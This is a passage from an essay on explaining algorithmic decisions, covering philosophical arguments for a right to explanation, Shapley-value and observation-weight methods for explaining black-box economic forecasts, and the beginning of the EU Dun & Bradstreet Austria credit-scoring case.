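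Abiri, however, uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief among the governed that power is exercised rightfully. A government could produce that belief with bad but persuasive reasons. Lazar guards against this by requiring an explanation to give people a justified understanding, not just the feeling of understanding.

A critic can accept the first two premises and reject the third. Citizens can find out who authorised a model, which laws limit its use, how it performed in tests and which groups it disadvantages, even if nobody can say why it gave a particular output. Abiri accepts a similar view, suggesting that an agency that cannot explain each decision could publish the principles behind the system, send short letters giving reasons when the consequences are serious, and give people a way to have decisions reviewed.

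Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that the public should get a justification of the system as a whole, covering its aims, how well its makers trained it to meet them, and who gains and loses. One of Pamuk's examples is the algorithm (not a machine-learning model) that the UK government used to predict school-leavers' A-level grades after it cancelled exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. If each student had learned only what would have raised their own grade, this pattern could have stayed hidden. Because the government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the spread of grades close to past years, people could trace the pattern to those choices, and two senior officials resigned after protests.

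Pamuk also uses the case against Lazar, since the algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and broke no discrimination law. Lazar can reply that power must serve justified ends as well as follow procedures. Still, the case suggests that an account of a system's aims and effects is more useful to the public than one of its calculations.

### Data handed over on trust

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, begin with informed consent. They describe consent as an agreement in which a person permits a firm to do something under a particular explanation. Someone applying for a credit card, for example, permits the firm to process their data in the way it explained beforehand. But firms that use machine learning often put data to new uses that nobody could have described when the customer agreed.

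Their first premise is that consent to such open-ended use is incomplete unless the customer has some assurance that the firm deserves trust. The second is that a firm's willingness to explain itself afterwards helps give this assurance in a way nothing else does. They conclude that explanations after the event help complete the original consent.

Someone a firm has harmed or wronged could demand a "remedial" explanation. When David and Jamie Hansson applied for the Apple Card in 2019, his credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge think the company owed her a specific and intelligible account, including which of her data it had used. Customers who haven't been harmed could still ask for an "updating" explanation of how a firm has used their data since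 they signed up.

The second premise is the weak point. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that people's trust in drugs nobody can fully explain depends on clinical trials and on institutions they believe will protect them. An independent audit might likewise reassure Jamie Hansson more than anything the card company said about itself. Kim and Routledge also acknowledge that the right loses much of its basis where an institution does not need consent. A tax authority, for instance, does not ask taxpayers whether it may process their returns.

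### Saying what a model is for

Officials can promise a benefits system that is both generous and strict on fraud without saying how much of one they would give up for the other. But to train a model, they have to specify the quantity it should optimise. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that explaining such models will therefore force policymakers to be more explicit about their values and expose trade-offs that had been implicit.

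Take a model that estimates the probability p that a benefit claim is fraudulent. Suppose officials think that stopping an honest claim is as bad as paying four fraudulent ones. The expected harm of stopping the payment is then 4 × (1 − p), and the expected harm of paying is p, so they should stop a payment only if

p > 4 × (1 − p), which means p > 0.8

An office that stops payments when the predicted probability that a recipient is ineligible reaches 0.5 treats wrongly stopping a payment as being as bad as wrongly continuing one, even if nobody there has said so. Once the cut-off is public, anyone can work out this value judgement and dispute it.

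Pamuk describes a policy for which the public lacks this kind of information. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for designated terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of students the tool identified. Pamuk asks, among other things, how the system weighs wrongly revoking a visa against missing a terrorist sympathiser.

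One objection is that vagueness can be useful in politics. Two parties may agree on a benefits law only because neither has had to say how many frauds it would let through to avoid rejecting one honest claim. A more damaging objection, at least for anyone who wants black-box models explained, is that a ministry can publish its objective and its cut-off without explaining any of the model's outputs. So this argument supports disclosing the choices people made, which those people already know, but gives little reason to find out how the model works inside.

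### Are officials any easier to explain?

People who make these demands of models often accept much less from human officials. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues made this complaint in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), arguing that human decisions are full of transparency problems too and that some proposals for explainable AI set an unrealistically high standard. People justify what they do by referring to their aims and beliefs, and nobody expects a judge to also explain the brain activity behind a ruling. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that decisions made with algorithms should need only a comparable kind of explanation.

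Babic and colleagues point out that when American appeals judges review a ruling, they look for errors and ask whether the stated reasons are sound. They do not try to discover what actually motivated the trial judge.

Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard of transparency than people, and described two kinds of situations where this applies. At least two differences between models and officials support a view like theirs.

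One reason is scale. A caseworker with an odd prejudice harms the people on one caseload, and a colleague may decide the next case differently, but a model repeats the same mistake wherever it is used. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm that informs decisions in American criminal courts about whether to detain people before trial. The head of its company could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another.

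The other difference is that people can question an official. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, claimants received denial notices that said "failure to cooperate". A state senator quoted by Vredenburgh said that claimants had once been able to call a caseworker and learn which document or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call. A caseworker's answer may leave out an unconscious bias, but it gives the claimant something to act on. A model has no reasons of its own to offer. In a passage quoted on downes.ca, the philosopher Elanor Taylor says that asking a model to explain itself is as wrongheaded as asking a cloud to explain why it rained.

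In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) take the charge of inconsistency further. They argue that defenders of such a right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science, and that nothing justifies this difference. But Vredenburgh applies the right to any institution that depends on informed self-advocacy, including a traditional bureaucracy, and Lazar's premises hold for any use of power. Under both arguments, consistency requires demanding better reasons from opaque officials too.

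The double-standard complaint does show that an agency need not explain the inner workings behind every output just because a computer produced it. But the agency must still justify its decisions. If anything, an agency that uses one model for a million cases has more to justify than a single caseworker does, because each of its choices affects so many people.

### Gaming, cost and lost accuracy

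If a tax authority publishes the signs of fraud that its model looks for, fraudsters will avoid them. Vredenburgh replies that explanations can tell people what produces the desired result, rather than which proxies the model measures. For example, a university ranking might use the number of sports facilities to measure how well students are cared for. A university that knows only this will build a gym, but if it learns what improves students' welfare, it may make those improvements instead. This works for people who want what the institution wants, such as borrowers who hope to repay, but it won't stop a determined fraudster. A tax authority therefore has good grounds to keep some signs secret, but this doesn't justify hiding how many honest taxpayers it wrongly investigates.

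Simple explanations may leave out what people need to know, and detailed ones may be too hard to use. Tailoring an explanation to each person would be expensive for the institution. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people with them, much as caseworkers do with welfare rules. Some models may be too complex for any simple description to be accurate. Vredenburgh would rule out using such a model to allocate serious harms, or things people are entitled to, if those people cannot learn how to comply with its rules. For competitive benefits such as jobs, rougher explanations can be enough.

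Ruling a model out may mean using a less accurate one. How much this matters depends partly on whether errors are counted before or after appeals. A black box might wrongly refuse 400 eligible people a year, and a readable model 500. If the readable model's reasons allow 150 of those 500 to win an appeal, while people refused by the black box have nothing to base an appeal on, the readable model leaves 350 people without their money and the black box leaves 400. With fewer than 100 successful appeals, the black box would do better. An agency that compares only the models' initial decisions cannot tell which model would leave fewer people wrongly refused. The case for the more accurate model is stronger in medicine, where a patient may not survive to appeal a missed diagnosis.

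### Forecasts about everyone

Suppose a central bank's black-box model forecasts 4% inflation, and the bank raises interest rates. A family's mortgage payments go up, although nobody has made a decision about that family. Does the bank owe the public reasons in the way a lender might owe them to an applicant?

Vredenburgh's argument applies only partly to the bank's inflation forecasts. Families plan around interest rates, so they need to know how the bank reacts to inflation, but they can plan without knowing why the model predicts 4%. They also have no personal record to correct. They still have an interest in having a say, which requires the bank to give reasons for its policy that people can debate. The argument from data and consent hardly applies, since the bank does not need each family's permission to forecast inflation.

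Lazar's argument applies best because the bank exercises power over a whole political community, the group to which Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations. Pamuk likewise argues that governments should justify algorithmic systems by the standards citizens expect for new policies, such as budget rules or changes to welfare benefits. Coyle and Weller's argument applies too. Training a model to minimise squared error penalises a forecast that is one point too high as much as one that is a point too low. If the bank would rather risk some unemployment than let inflation run too high, it should tell the public.

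Karlan and Kugelberg could fairly ask why this forecast needs more justification than the older economic models that most citizens never understood either. The duty is the same, but harder to carry out with a black box. With a simple formula, the bank's economists could say which predictors raised the forecast, and outside economists could argue with them. If the bank can no longer explain its forecast this way, it has to give its critics something else to examine, such as its test results, rival forecasts and its reasons for acting on this one.

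### Telling justification from persuasion

An institution can also use explanations mainly to win people over. Reijers (2026), in *Explainable AI as a Rhetorical Technology*, links this persuasive side of explainable AI to risks including domination and conformism. Babic and colleagues complain that some common explanation methods merely rationalise a prediction after the model has made it. A useful test of any reason an institution offers is whether it could have offered the same reason if the decision had been wrong.

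The test follows from how evidence works. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a decision is right once someone has offered a reason for it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of having this reason if the decision is right / chance of having it if the decision is wrong)

Suppose officials are as likely to be right as wrong. If they could offer a certain reason in 95% of the cases where they are right and 90% of the cases where they are wrong, hearing it raises the chance that they are right from 50% to only about 51%. Another reason might sound just as convincing in a speech, but if they could offer it in 80% of the cases where they are right and 20% of the cases where they are wrong, hearing it raises the chance to 80%.

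Suppose a minister wants to cut housing benefit by 5% because a black-box model forecasts that spending on it will exceed the budget by 2 billion next year. The cut could be wrong because the forecast is too high, because the cut would save less than the minister claims, or because it would hurt people whom the government ought to protect. A reason may rule out one of these mistakes and have no bearing on the others.

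| Reason the minister offers | Would it be available if the cut were wrong? |
|---|---|
| An advanced model forecasts overspending | Yes. A bad model produces a forecast too. |
| A chart shows five years of rising spending | Yes. The chart would look the same if the rise were about to end. |
| Over ten years of tests, the model's error was half that of a no-change rule | Probably not, if the model were unreliable. Yes, if the cut were wrong for another reason. |
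| An independent study found that an earlier cut saved most of what the government had expected | Probably not, if such cuts saved little. Yes, if the forecast were too high. |
| An outside estimate shows that the cut would push hardly any families into poverty | Probably not, if it would push many into poverty. Yes, if no cut were needed. |

The model and the chart may persuade many voters, but they do little to justify the cut. The other three reasons are better, and the minister needs all of them, because an accurate forecast of overspending does not show that a cut would save money or that these claimants should bear it. Even together, they do not settle whether the government should have raised taxes instead. That is partly a question of values, which need a different test: whether the minister's principle would ever have counted against the cut. "We must live within our means" supports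 a cut to any programme, so it cannot justify cutting housing benefit in particular.

The minister may have wanted this cut for years, which gives critics cause to check whether the ministry tried several models and published the most alarming forecast. It doesn't make the reasons for the cut bad, any more than a judge's private motives make a ruling unsound. The minister could have guarded against selective use of forecasts by naming the model in advance and promising to drop the cut if the forecast overspend was below 1 billion. The model could then have produced a figure that left the minister without an argument, so its forecast of 2 billion would be stronger evidence for the cut.

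## How can a black-box economic forecast be explained to those who act on it?

Suppose a central bank's model forecasts that inflation will be 4% next year, twice the bank's target. If the forecast is high because people are spending more than firms can supply, the committee that sets interest rates will probably raise them. If it is high because oil prices jumped, the committee may wait, since such jumps often raise inflation only temporarily. The forecast is 4% in both cases, so the committee can't decide what to do from the number alone.

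The committee also has to explain its choice. Central banks publish their forecasts with a narrative about what is driving the economy, partly to keep inflation expectations close to the target, as Bank of England economists Buckmann and Potjagailo explain in *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods* (2025). Goulet Coulombe says in *A Meditation on An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow* (2022) that policymakers arguably care more about the interpretation of a forecast than about the forecast itself.

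### Is the black box worth explaining?

*An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow with an Application to Economic Forecasting* (Buckmann and Joseph, 2023) sets out a three-step procedure. An analyst compares the black box with simpler models, measures how much each predictor contributes to the forecasts, and tests whether those contributions were related to what later happened. The comparison comes first because explaining a black box is wasted work if a simpler one forecasts just as well.

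They tried this on the US unemployment rate, forecasting its change over the following year. They chose nine predictors by hand to represent different parts of the economy, such as industrial production, consumer spending, share prices and business loans, and added the latest change in unemployment as a tenth. Each model made 359 forecasts for the months from January 1990 to November 2019, after training only on earlier data. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average size of the misses in percentage points, using figures from the 2022 working-paper version.

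| Model | 1990s | September 2008 to 2019 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.460 | 0.718 | 0.559 |
| Support vector regression | 0.470 | 0.709 | 0.565 |
| Random forest | 0.472 | 0.762 | 0.581 |
| Neural network | 0.468 | 0.762 | 0.589 |
| Autoregression (past unemployment only) | 0.472 | 0.811 | 0.608 |
| Straight-line formula, ten predictors | 0.516 | 0.872 | 0.648 |

Over the whole period, gradient boosting's error was 14% smaller than the straight-line formula's, and much of this lead came after the financial crisis. It also began to forecast higher unemployment earlier in the crisis, but underestimated the rise. Its lead over the autoregression is less certain. The usual significance test is biased for that comparison, and when Buckmann and Joseph adjusted it for the twelve-month horizon, they found no significant difference between the random forest and the autoregression.

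The answer also depends on how far ahead the bank wants to forecast. At one, three and six months, the autoregression was about as accurate as any of the black boxes. A bank that cared only about the next six months could have used the autoregression, which needs no special explanation.

### Dividing a forecast among its predictors

For the second step, Buckmann and Joseph recommend Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a forecast, they divide the difference between the forecast and a baseline, usually the model's average forecast, among the predictors.

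Suppose a ministry's model forecasts unemployment of 5.2% from two predictors, new benefit claims and share prices (the figures are invented). Its baseline forecast, with no information about either, is 4.0%. It forecasts 4.6% with the claims data alone and 4.2% with share prices alone. How much each predictor adds to the forecast depends on which one the ministry puts in first.

| Order | Added by claims | Added by share prices |
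|---|---|---|
| Claims first | 4.6 − 4.0 = 0.6 | 5.2 − 4.6 = 0.6 |
| Share prices first | 5.2 − 4.2 = 1.0 | 4.2 − 4.0 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The two Shapley values add up to 1.2 points, exactly the gap between 4.0% and 5.2%. On their own, claims add 0.6 points and share prices 0.2, a total of 0.8. The other 0.4 points appear only when the model has both, perhaps because its trees raise the forecast more for rising claims when share prices are also falling. The Shapley calculation splits this joint effect equally, adding 0.2 points to each value.

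For any number of predictors n, the Shapley value of predictor k is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and k) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other predictors, including the empty set. |S| is the number of predictors in S, and f(S) is the forecast when only those predictors are known. The last bracket is the change in the forecast when k is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the predictors in S come before k. With two predictors, this fraction is always 1/2, so the contribution of claims is 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 1.0 = 0.8.

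The analyst finds the forecast "with claims alone" by running the existing model many times with this month's claims and share prices from other months, then averaging the results. This can combine values that would never occur together, such as the claims of a deep slump and the share prices of a boom, which is one reason Shapley values can mislead. The number of sets also doubles with each added predictor. Ten predictors have 1,024 sets and 97 have about 10²⁹, so software usually works from a sample. For their two most accurate models, Buckmann and Joseph found that 100 sampled sets gave almost the same values as 2,000.

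They prefer Shapley values to other ways of dividing a forecast among its predictors because, they say, no other method combines three properties. The values add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline, a predictor that the model ignores gets zero, and a predictor that matters more in one model than in another gets a larger value in the first.

Shapley values describe the model, not causes in the economy. A change in benefit rules, such as the ministry's extension of benefits, can change the number of claims, and therefore the forecast, without anyone losing or finding a job. The ministry can say that claims account for 0.8 of the 1.2 points by which its model's forecast exceeds the baseline, but not that rising claims will add 0.8 points to unemployment. Shapley values also don't show whether the forecast is accurate, since they add up to the difference between the forecast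 and the baseline either way.

### Patterns across many forecasts

A committee will also want to know what the model usually relies on. Buckmann and Joseph calculated each predictor's share of the Shapley values for each forecast, ignoring plus and minus signs, and averaged the shares over all 359 forecasts. In the gradient boosting model, industrial production accounted for 22%, share prices for 19%, and consumption and past unemployment for about 18% each. Consumer prices and the money supply accounted for about 2% each.

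An older measure, permutation importance, gave a different ranking. The analyst shuffles one predictor's values among the months and sees how much the model's error grows. This measures how much the predictor improves accuracy, so the analyst can't calculate it until the outcomes are known. A committee asking about next year's forecast needs something like Shapley values, which require only the forecast.

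Plotting a predictor's Shapley values against its observed values shows the shape of its effect on the forecast. In a linear model this shape is always a straight line, but in all four machine-learning methods the effect of share prices was curved. A large fall in share prices raised the unemployment forecast a lot, while a large rise lowered it only a little. A committee that knows this will be less reassured about unemployment when the stock market is booming.

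The models forecast a larger further rise in unemployment after a moderate rise than after a very big one, so the effect of past unemployment was hump-shaped. Many of the months with very big rises fell in recessions, and the gradient boosting model seems to have learned to distinguish recessions from normal times without being given the recession dates. When Buckmann and Joseph added them, the model's error fell only from 0.559 to 0.554.

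### Testing the contributions

An analyst can describe perfectly how a model uses oil prices even if oil prices made its forecasts worse. The third step, which Buckmann and Joseph call a Shapley regression, checks each predictor's contributions against the outcomes. It fits a straight-line formula in which the Shapley values take the place of the predictors:

actual change = constant + β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + βₙφₙ + error

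If a predictor's β is 1, its contributions were about the right size on average. If β is above 1, the model reacted too weakly to that predictor, and if it is between 0 and 1, the model reacted too strongly. Suppose claims contribute 0.8 points to a forecast and their β is 1.5. Based on past data, a contribution of 1.2 points would have been better. A β of zero means the contributions were useless, and a negative β means they pointed the wrong way, so the test checks whether the data rule out a β of zero or less.

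For gradient boosting, six of the ten predictors passed at the 1% level. Industrial production had a β of 1.13 and share prices 0.94, so the model used both about as strongly as it should have. Business loans also passed, but their β of 3.09 means that the model responded to them much too weakly. Personal income, oil prices, consumer prices and the money supply failed. An analyst briefing a committee could therefore base an explanation on industrial production and share prices, with little reason to mention oil.

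Passing the test applies only to the period tested and, like the Shapley values, does not establish a cause. Each forecast covers a year and a new one is made every month, so the forecasts overlap, and the 359 of them provide far fewer separate pieces of evidence.

### What to show to whom

A committee member doesn't need every output that Buckmann and Joseph describe. They distinguish analysts, who run the models, from managers, who collect findings from several teams, and from decision-makers and the people they answer to. They suggest an audience for most of the outputs, though they say no scheme will suit every institution.

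| Output | Suggested audience |
|---|---|
| Table comparing the models' errors | Managers and decision-makers |
| Chart of forecasts against outcomes | Managers and decision-makers |
| Ranking of predictors by Shapley value | Decision-makers, for the best model only |
| Charts of the shape of each predictor's effect | Analysts for all models; decision-makers for one model, if the result is robust |
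| Shapley regression | Analysts for all models; decision-makers for the best model, if they are used to regression tables |
| Checks on settings, such as the length of the training data | Managers |
| Checks on data revisions and random variation | Analysts |

This is sensible advice for a busy committee, but it means that the committee sees the narrative that goes with one model, while only the analysts see most of the disagreements between models. To judge how far to trust that narrative, the committee should at least ask whether the other models led to a different one.

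### The past episodes behind a forecast

Policymakers often argue from precedent. One committee member may think the economy looks like 1974 and another that it looks like 1990. A list of predictors does little to settle this, but many black-box forecasts can also be written as a weighted sum of past outcomes:

forecast = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is a past outcome, such as the rise in unemployment after a certain month, and each w is its weight in the forecast. These observation weights show which historical episodes the forecast draws on.

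The labour ministry's 500 trees show where the weights come from. Before the first tree, the forecast is simply the average of all past outcomes, 0.1 points in the earlier example. If there are 400 past months, each has a weight of 1/400. The first tree puts the current month in a group whose outcomes were 0.8 points above that average, so the group's own average is 0.9. The procedure adds a tenth of the 0.8 points, which is the same as taking nine tenths of the overall average and one tenth of the group's average:

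0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

If the group contains 20 months, each of them now has a weight of 0.9/400 + 0.1/20 = 0.00725, while every other month has 0.9/400 = 0.00225. Months that fall on the same side of every split in the tree as the current month therefore count about three times as much as the rest. Each further tree changes the weights again, and some may become negative.

*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) uses observation weights to explain forecasts from a new kind of gradient boosting. Ordinary trees need many yes–no questions to approximate a straight line, which wastes scarce data when a predictor has a simple effect. New benefit claims, for example, raise measured unemployment almost mechanically. The method therefore combines small trees with straight-line corrections. One version alternates between them on a fixed schedule, and another tries both at each step and keeps whichever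 does better on data left out of that step.

One of Goulet Coulombe's examples is the unemployment forecast for the second quarter of 2009, near the trough of the Great Recession. The alternating version forecast 0.98 and the outcome was 1.03, on the paper's transformed scale for unemployment. The four quarters from spring 2008 to early 2009 had the largest weight of any four-quarter period, 0.350. Most of that weight came through the straight-line corrections, which he interprets as a rule that fast rises in unemployment tend to continue. The next largest weight, 0.241, went to the four quarters from late 1974, when unemployment nearly doubled after the oil embargo and a rise in US interest rates. The forecast also drew on the other past recessions, but less heavily.

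The formula multiplies each year's weight by the outcome that followed, so a weight of 0.350 does not mean that 35% of the forecast came from that year. The weights still give a committee specific years to debate. If a member argues that the oil embargo made 1974 a special case, an analyst can work out how much of the forecast depends on that year.

The past episodes a forecast ignores can be as informative as those it uses. For housing construction in the third quarter of 2022, when US mortgage rates had roughly doubled within a year, the forecast drew on the months just before and on 1981, another time of very high interest rates. It gave almost no weight to the housing crash of 2007 and 2008. Goulet Coulombe finds this sensible because risky lending, not the cost of borrowing, caused that crash. The model gave negative weights to quarters around 1983, when construction had rebounded by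 about 60% as interest rates fell, so it treated that period as the opposite of 2022.

### Recession warnings that came to nothing

These are good stories, and the short-term unemployment forecasts behind them were also good before the pandemic. The table shows the root mean squared error of several unemployment forecasts divided by that of a simple autoregression, so a figure below 1 means the forecast was more accurate than that benchmark.

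| Forecast | One quarter ahead, 2007–2019 | One quarter ahead, 2022–2025 | Four quarters ahead, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees and lines, alternating | 0.68 | 1.41 | 1.16 |
| Trees and lines, competing | 0.67 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| Ordinary gradient boosting | 0.86 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| Survey of professional forecasters | 1.07 | 1.15 | 0.49 |

The new method beat the autoregression by about a third before the pandemic but did clearly worse afterwards. The later period has only 13 quarters, and the autoregression itself did badly in it, so Goulet Coulombe advises using these figures to rank the models, not to judge how good each one was.

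The models had signalled a recession after the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates in 2022, but none came. In forecasts of industrial production, one source of the false signal was the production of materials for nondurable goods. This had usually fallen sharply before earlier recessions, but it was no longer a reliable indicator after the pandemic disrupted supply chains. According to Goulet Coulombe, only the professional forecasters, who could judge what was unusual this time, avoided predicting a recession.

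In 2022, an analyst explaining the forecast could have told the committee that part of the recession warning came from materials production, and somebody might have asked whether supply problems had distorted it. But the explanation would have sounded reasonable, because interest rates had gone up, factories were making fewer materials, and in the past this had meant recession. Goulet Coulombe could show that materials production had made the forecasts worse only because he knew the outcomes. A forecast can be false even when its explanation is faithful to the model and agrees with economic history, especially when a shock or a change of policy has broken the old pattern, as Lucas warned in his critique.

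### Building the economics into the model

Shapley values and observation weights explain an already trained model. Buckmann and Potjagailo doubt that Shapley values are enough for economic policy. A committee wants to understand the economy and not just one month's forecast, and an analyst would need to study many Shapley values to understand a model in which many variables interact. They suggest designing the model from the start so that economists can interpret its parts.

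The analyst sorts the predictors into blocks, such as demand, supply and expectations, and trains a flexible model for each. The forecast is the sum:

forecast = f₁(demand) + f₂(supply) + f₃(expectations)

A predictor can have joint effects with others in its own block but not with predictors in other blocks. In the example of claims and share prices, 0.4 points appeared only when the model had both predictors. If they were in separate blocks and kept their individual effects, the forecast would be 4.0 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 4.8%. Claims would add 0.6 points whichever predictor the ministry added first, so it would not need to average over orders. But if the joint effect is real, the forecast would be 0.4 points too low.

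Blocks may not be enough to separate demand from supply. Fast growth can accompany high inflation when people are spending more, or low inflation when firms can produce more cheaply. The analyst can therefore restrict the direction of effects so that, if the other predictors stay the same, higher growth cannot lower the inflation forecast through the demand block or raise it through the supply block.

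Buckmann and Potjagailo describe a model of UK inflation that they built this way with a colleague. It has a block for the trend, which uses people's inflation expectations, and separate blocks for domestic demand, global demand, domestic supply and global supply. In tests on unseen data, it forecast as well as a random forest and ordinary gradient boosting. It attributes the recent surge in inflation to strong supply effects, a positive contribution from demand and a rise in the trend. This breakdown is much closer to what a rate-setting committee needs than a list of a hundred Shapley values.

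Restrictions can make a model less accurate, but they can also help when data are scarce, because they stop it from fitting accidental patterns. Buckmann and Potjagailo say it is still an open question how models with a separate curve for each predictor compare with black boxes in economic forecasting. They also acknowledge that restrictions do not turn a predictive model into a causal one. If the analyst has forced the model to predict higher inflation when demand is stronger, a chart showing that relationship is not evidence that it exists, because the data determined only the size of the effect.

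### An exact account of trend inflation

*Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) presents a more recent model that combines economic structure with Shapley values. The model estimates US trend inflation, the part of inflation that persists after temporary price movements have passed. Most existing models treat changes in the trend as random, so an economist using one of them can explain a rise to a policymaker only as an unpredictable shock.

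Montes-Galdón, who works at the European Central Bank, replaces the shock with a signal that a neural network calculates from 122 monthly indicators:

trend this month = θ × trend last month + (1 − θ) × signal

The number θ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trend moves. Only the signal can change the trend's course, so every movement in the trend can be divided among nine groups of indicators, such as employment, housing, and money and credit. Nine groups form only 512 possible sets, so the groups' Shapley values can be calculated exactly rather than estimated from a sample.

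He estimates one trend that fits current inflation and another that best predicts inflation over the next year. In early 2021, professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.2% over the next year, while the forward-looking trend pointed to almost 4%, which was closer to the actual 7.3%. Over the whole post-pandemic test, though, the model's forecasts were only about as accurate as those of an autoregression.

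Montes-Galdón built two versions of the neural network. One uses each month's indicators on their own. The other first averages them with those of past months, giving more weight to recent months and to months with similar conditions. The table shows, in percentage points, how each version divides the rise in the forward-looking trend from January 2019 to its peak in March 2021.

| Group of indicators | Each month on its own | Averaged with past months |
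|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| Employment | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Money and credit | 0.66 | 2.78 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Prices | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Housing | −0.37 | −0.41 |
| Other | −0.17 | 0.53 |
| Total rise | 4.91 | 5.56 |

(The totals include a small change in the baseline, so the columns do not add up exactly.)

An economist using the first column would say that the recovery in jobs and output drove the rise, while one using the second would name the surge in money and credit as the main cause. That surge came within a few months in the spring of 2020. It affects the results of a model that treats each month separately only in those months, but it affects the results of a model that averages over past months for some time afterwards. When Montes-Galdón removed the past months of money and credit from the averages, that group's contribution fell from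 2.78 points to 1.31.

Each column correctly divides its own model's trend. Neither version forecast inflation significantly better than the other after the pandemic, so accuracy is no reason to give the committee one account over the other. Montes-Galdón treats the difference between the accounts as uncertainty about which model is right.

### When the data do not choose the story

Goulet Coulombe had raised this problem in 2022, in a discussion of the unemployment study at the Bank of England. Buckmann and Joseph had also tried 97 predictors instead of ten, condensed into a few summary variables that capture how the predictors move together. A linear formula with three of these variables had an error of 0.54, against 0.56 for gradient boosting with the hand-picked predictors. Goulet Coulombe told his audience that both options had drawbacks. The formula was simple, but its three variables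 were "mostly incomprehensible", and the black box used nine predictors that somebody had picked semi-arbitrarily. He concluded that when two models' errors are this close, the interpretation is a choice, even though the interpretation is what matters most for policy.

The choice of predictors can change the explanation. With the hand-picked predictors, the black-box models showed the hump-shaped effect of past unemployment. When Buckmann and Joseph instead trained a random forest on two of the summary variables, its error was slightly lower than gradient boosting's, but the hump disappeared. An analyst could tell a committee that very large rises in unemployment tend not to last, or leave this out, and could defend either briefing with a model that forecasts well.

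One reply is that forecasters can change which model they rely on over time. The preliminary paper *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines three forecasts of UK inflation: one based only on past inflation, one on a large set of economic indicators, and one on tens of thousands of individual shop prices a month. An algorithm gives more weight to the forecasts that have recently been more accurate. Before 2020 it relied mainly on the past-inflation forecast. It then shifted towards the shop-price forecast, whose weight peaked in 2023. The combined forecast was about as accurate as the past-inflation forecast before 2020, and more accurate afterwards at every horizon from one to 24 months.

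The shifting weights show a committee when each source of information became useful, and no analyst selected that timing. But the analyst still chooses which forecasts to include, and the weights shift only after some of them have gone wrong. If two models keep forecasting equally well, their records give no reason to prefer one.

Analysts can also report only what the competing models agree on. The four machine-learning methods in the unemployment study work very differently but produced nearly the same shapes when given the same ten predictors. Both versions of the trend inflation model attribute more of the rise in the current trend to employment than to any other group, and almost none of the rise in the forward-looking trend to prices. A committee can trust such shared results more than a result from only one model. But agreement is weaker evidence when the models share predictors. When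 the methods in the unemployment study used all 97 predictors, the shapes no longer matched.

Economic theory can help to break a tie between models, and Goulet Coulombe thinks hardly anyone will believe an interpretation of a black box that makes no economic sense. But if analysts use theory to choose which model the committee hears about, they should tell the committee. Otherwise it may take the model's agreement with the theory as independent support for the theory. Analysts can reduce this danger by choosing the predictors on stated economic grounds before they see the results. Goulet Coulombe's complaint also applies to simple models, since Breiman had pointed out that different simple formulas could pass the same checks and lead to conflicting conclusions.

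The choice between the two accounts sometimes makes no difference to the decision. In both versions of Montes-Galdón's model, the rise in trend inflation did not come mostly from temporary movements in energy prices, so either account gives the committee a reason not to simply wait for inflation to pass. The two accounts suggest different answers about whether slower growth in money and credit would have kept inflation down, but choosing one would not settle the question, because Montes-Galdón is clear that the contributions do not identify causes. The committee would need other evidence, such as a study of what happened after earlier changes in the supply of money and credit.

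## What must a person refused a loan or a benefit be told?

A person refused a loan or a benefit usually receives only a letter, and the law determines how much the lender or agency must explain in it or add on request. The European Union's leading ruling on this arose from a mobile phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month.

### The refused phone contract

An operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, known in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it did not have to disclose anything further. So far it had told her little except that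 it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour, finding that she could not tell from this answer how the agency had predicted her behaviour. The judgment was final, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce it, declined because it thought the agency had already explained enough. The agency had told CK nothing new since the judgment.

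CK challenged the council in Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over. The expert's list included the personal data behind the score, the formula, and the value the agency had given CK on each factor. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answers.

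The court wanted such a check because any company could give people false information if they could not verify what it told them. The score that the agency had disclosed to CK indicated very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. In 2022 the court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, which answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

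### Who made the decision?

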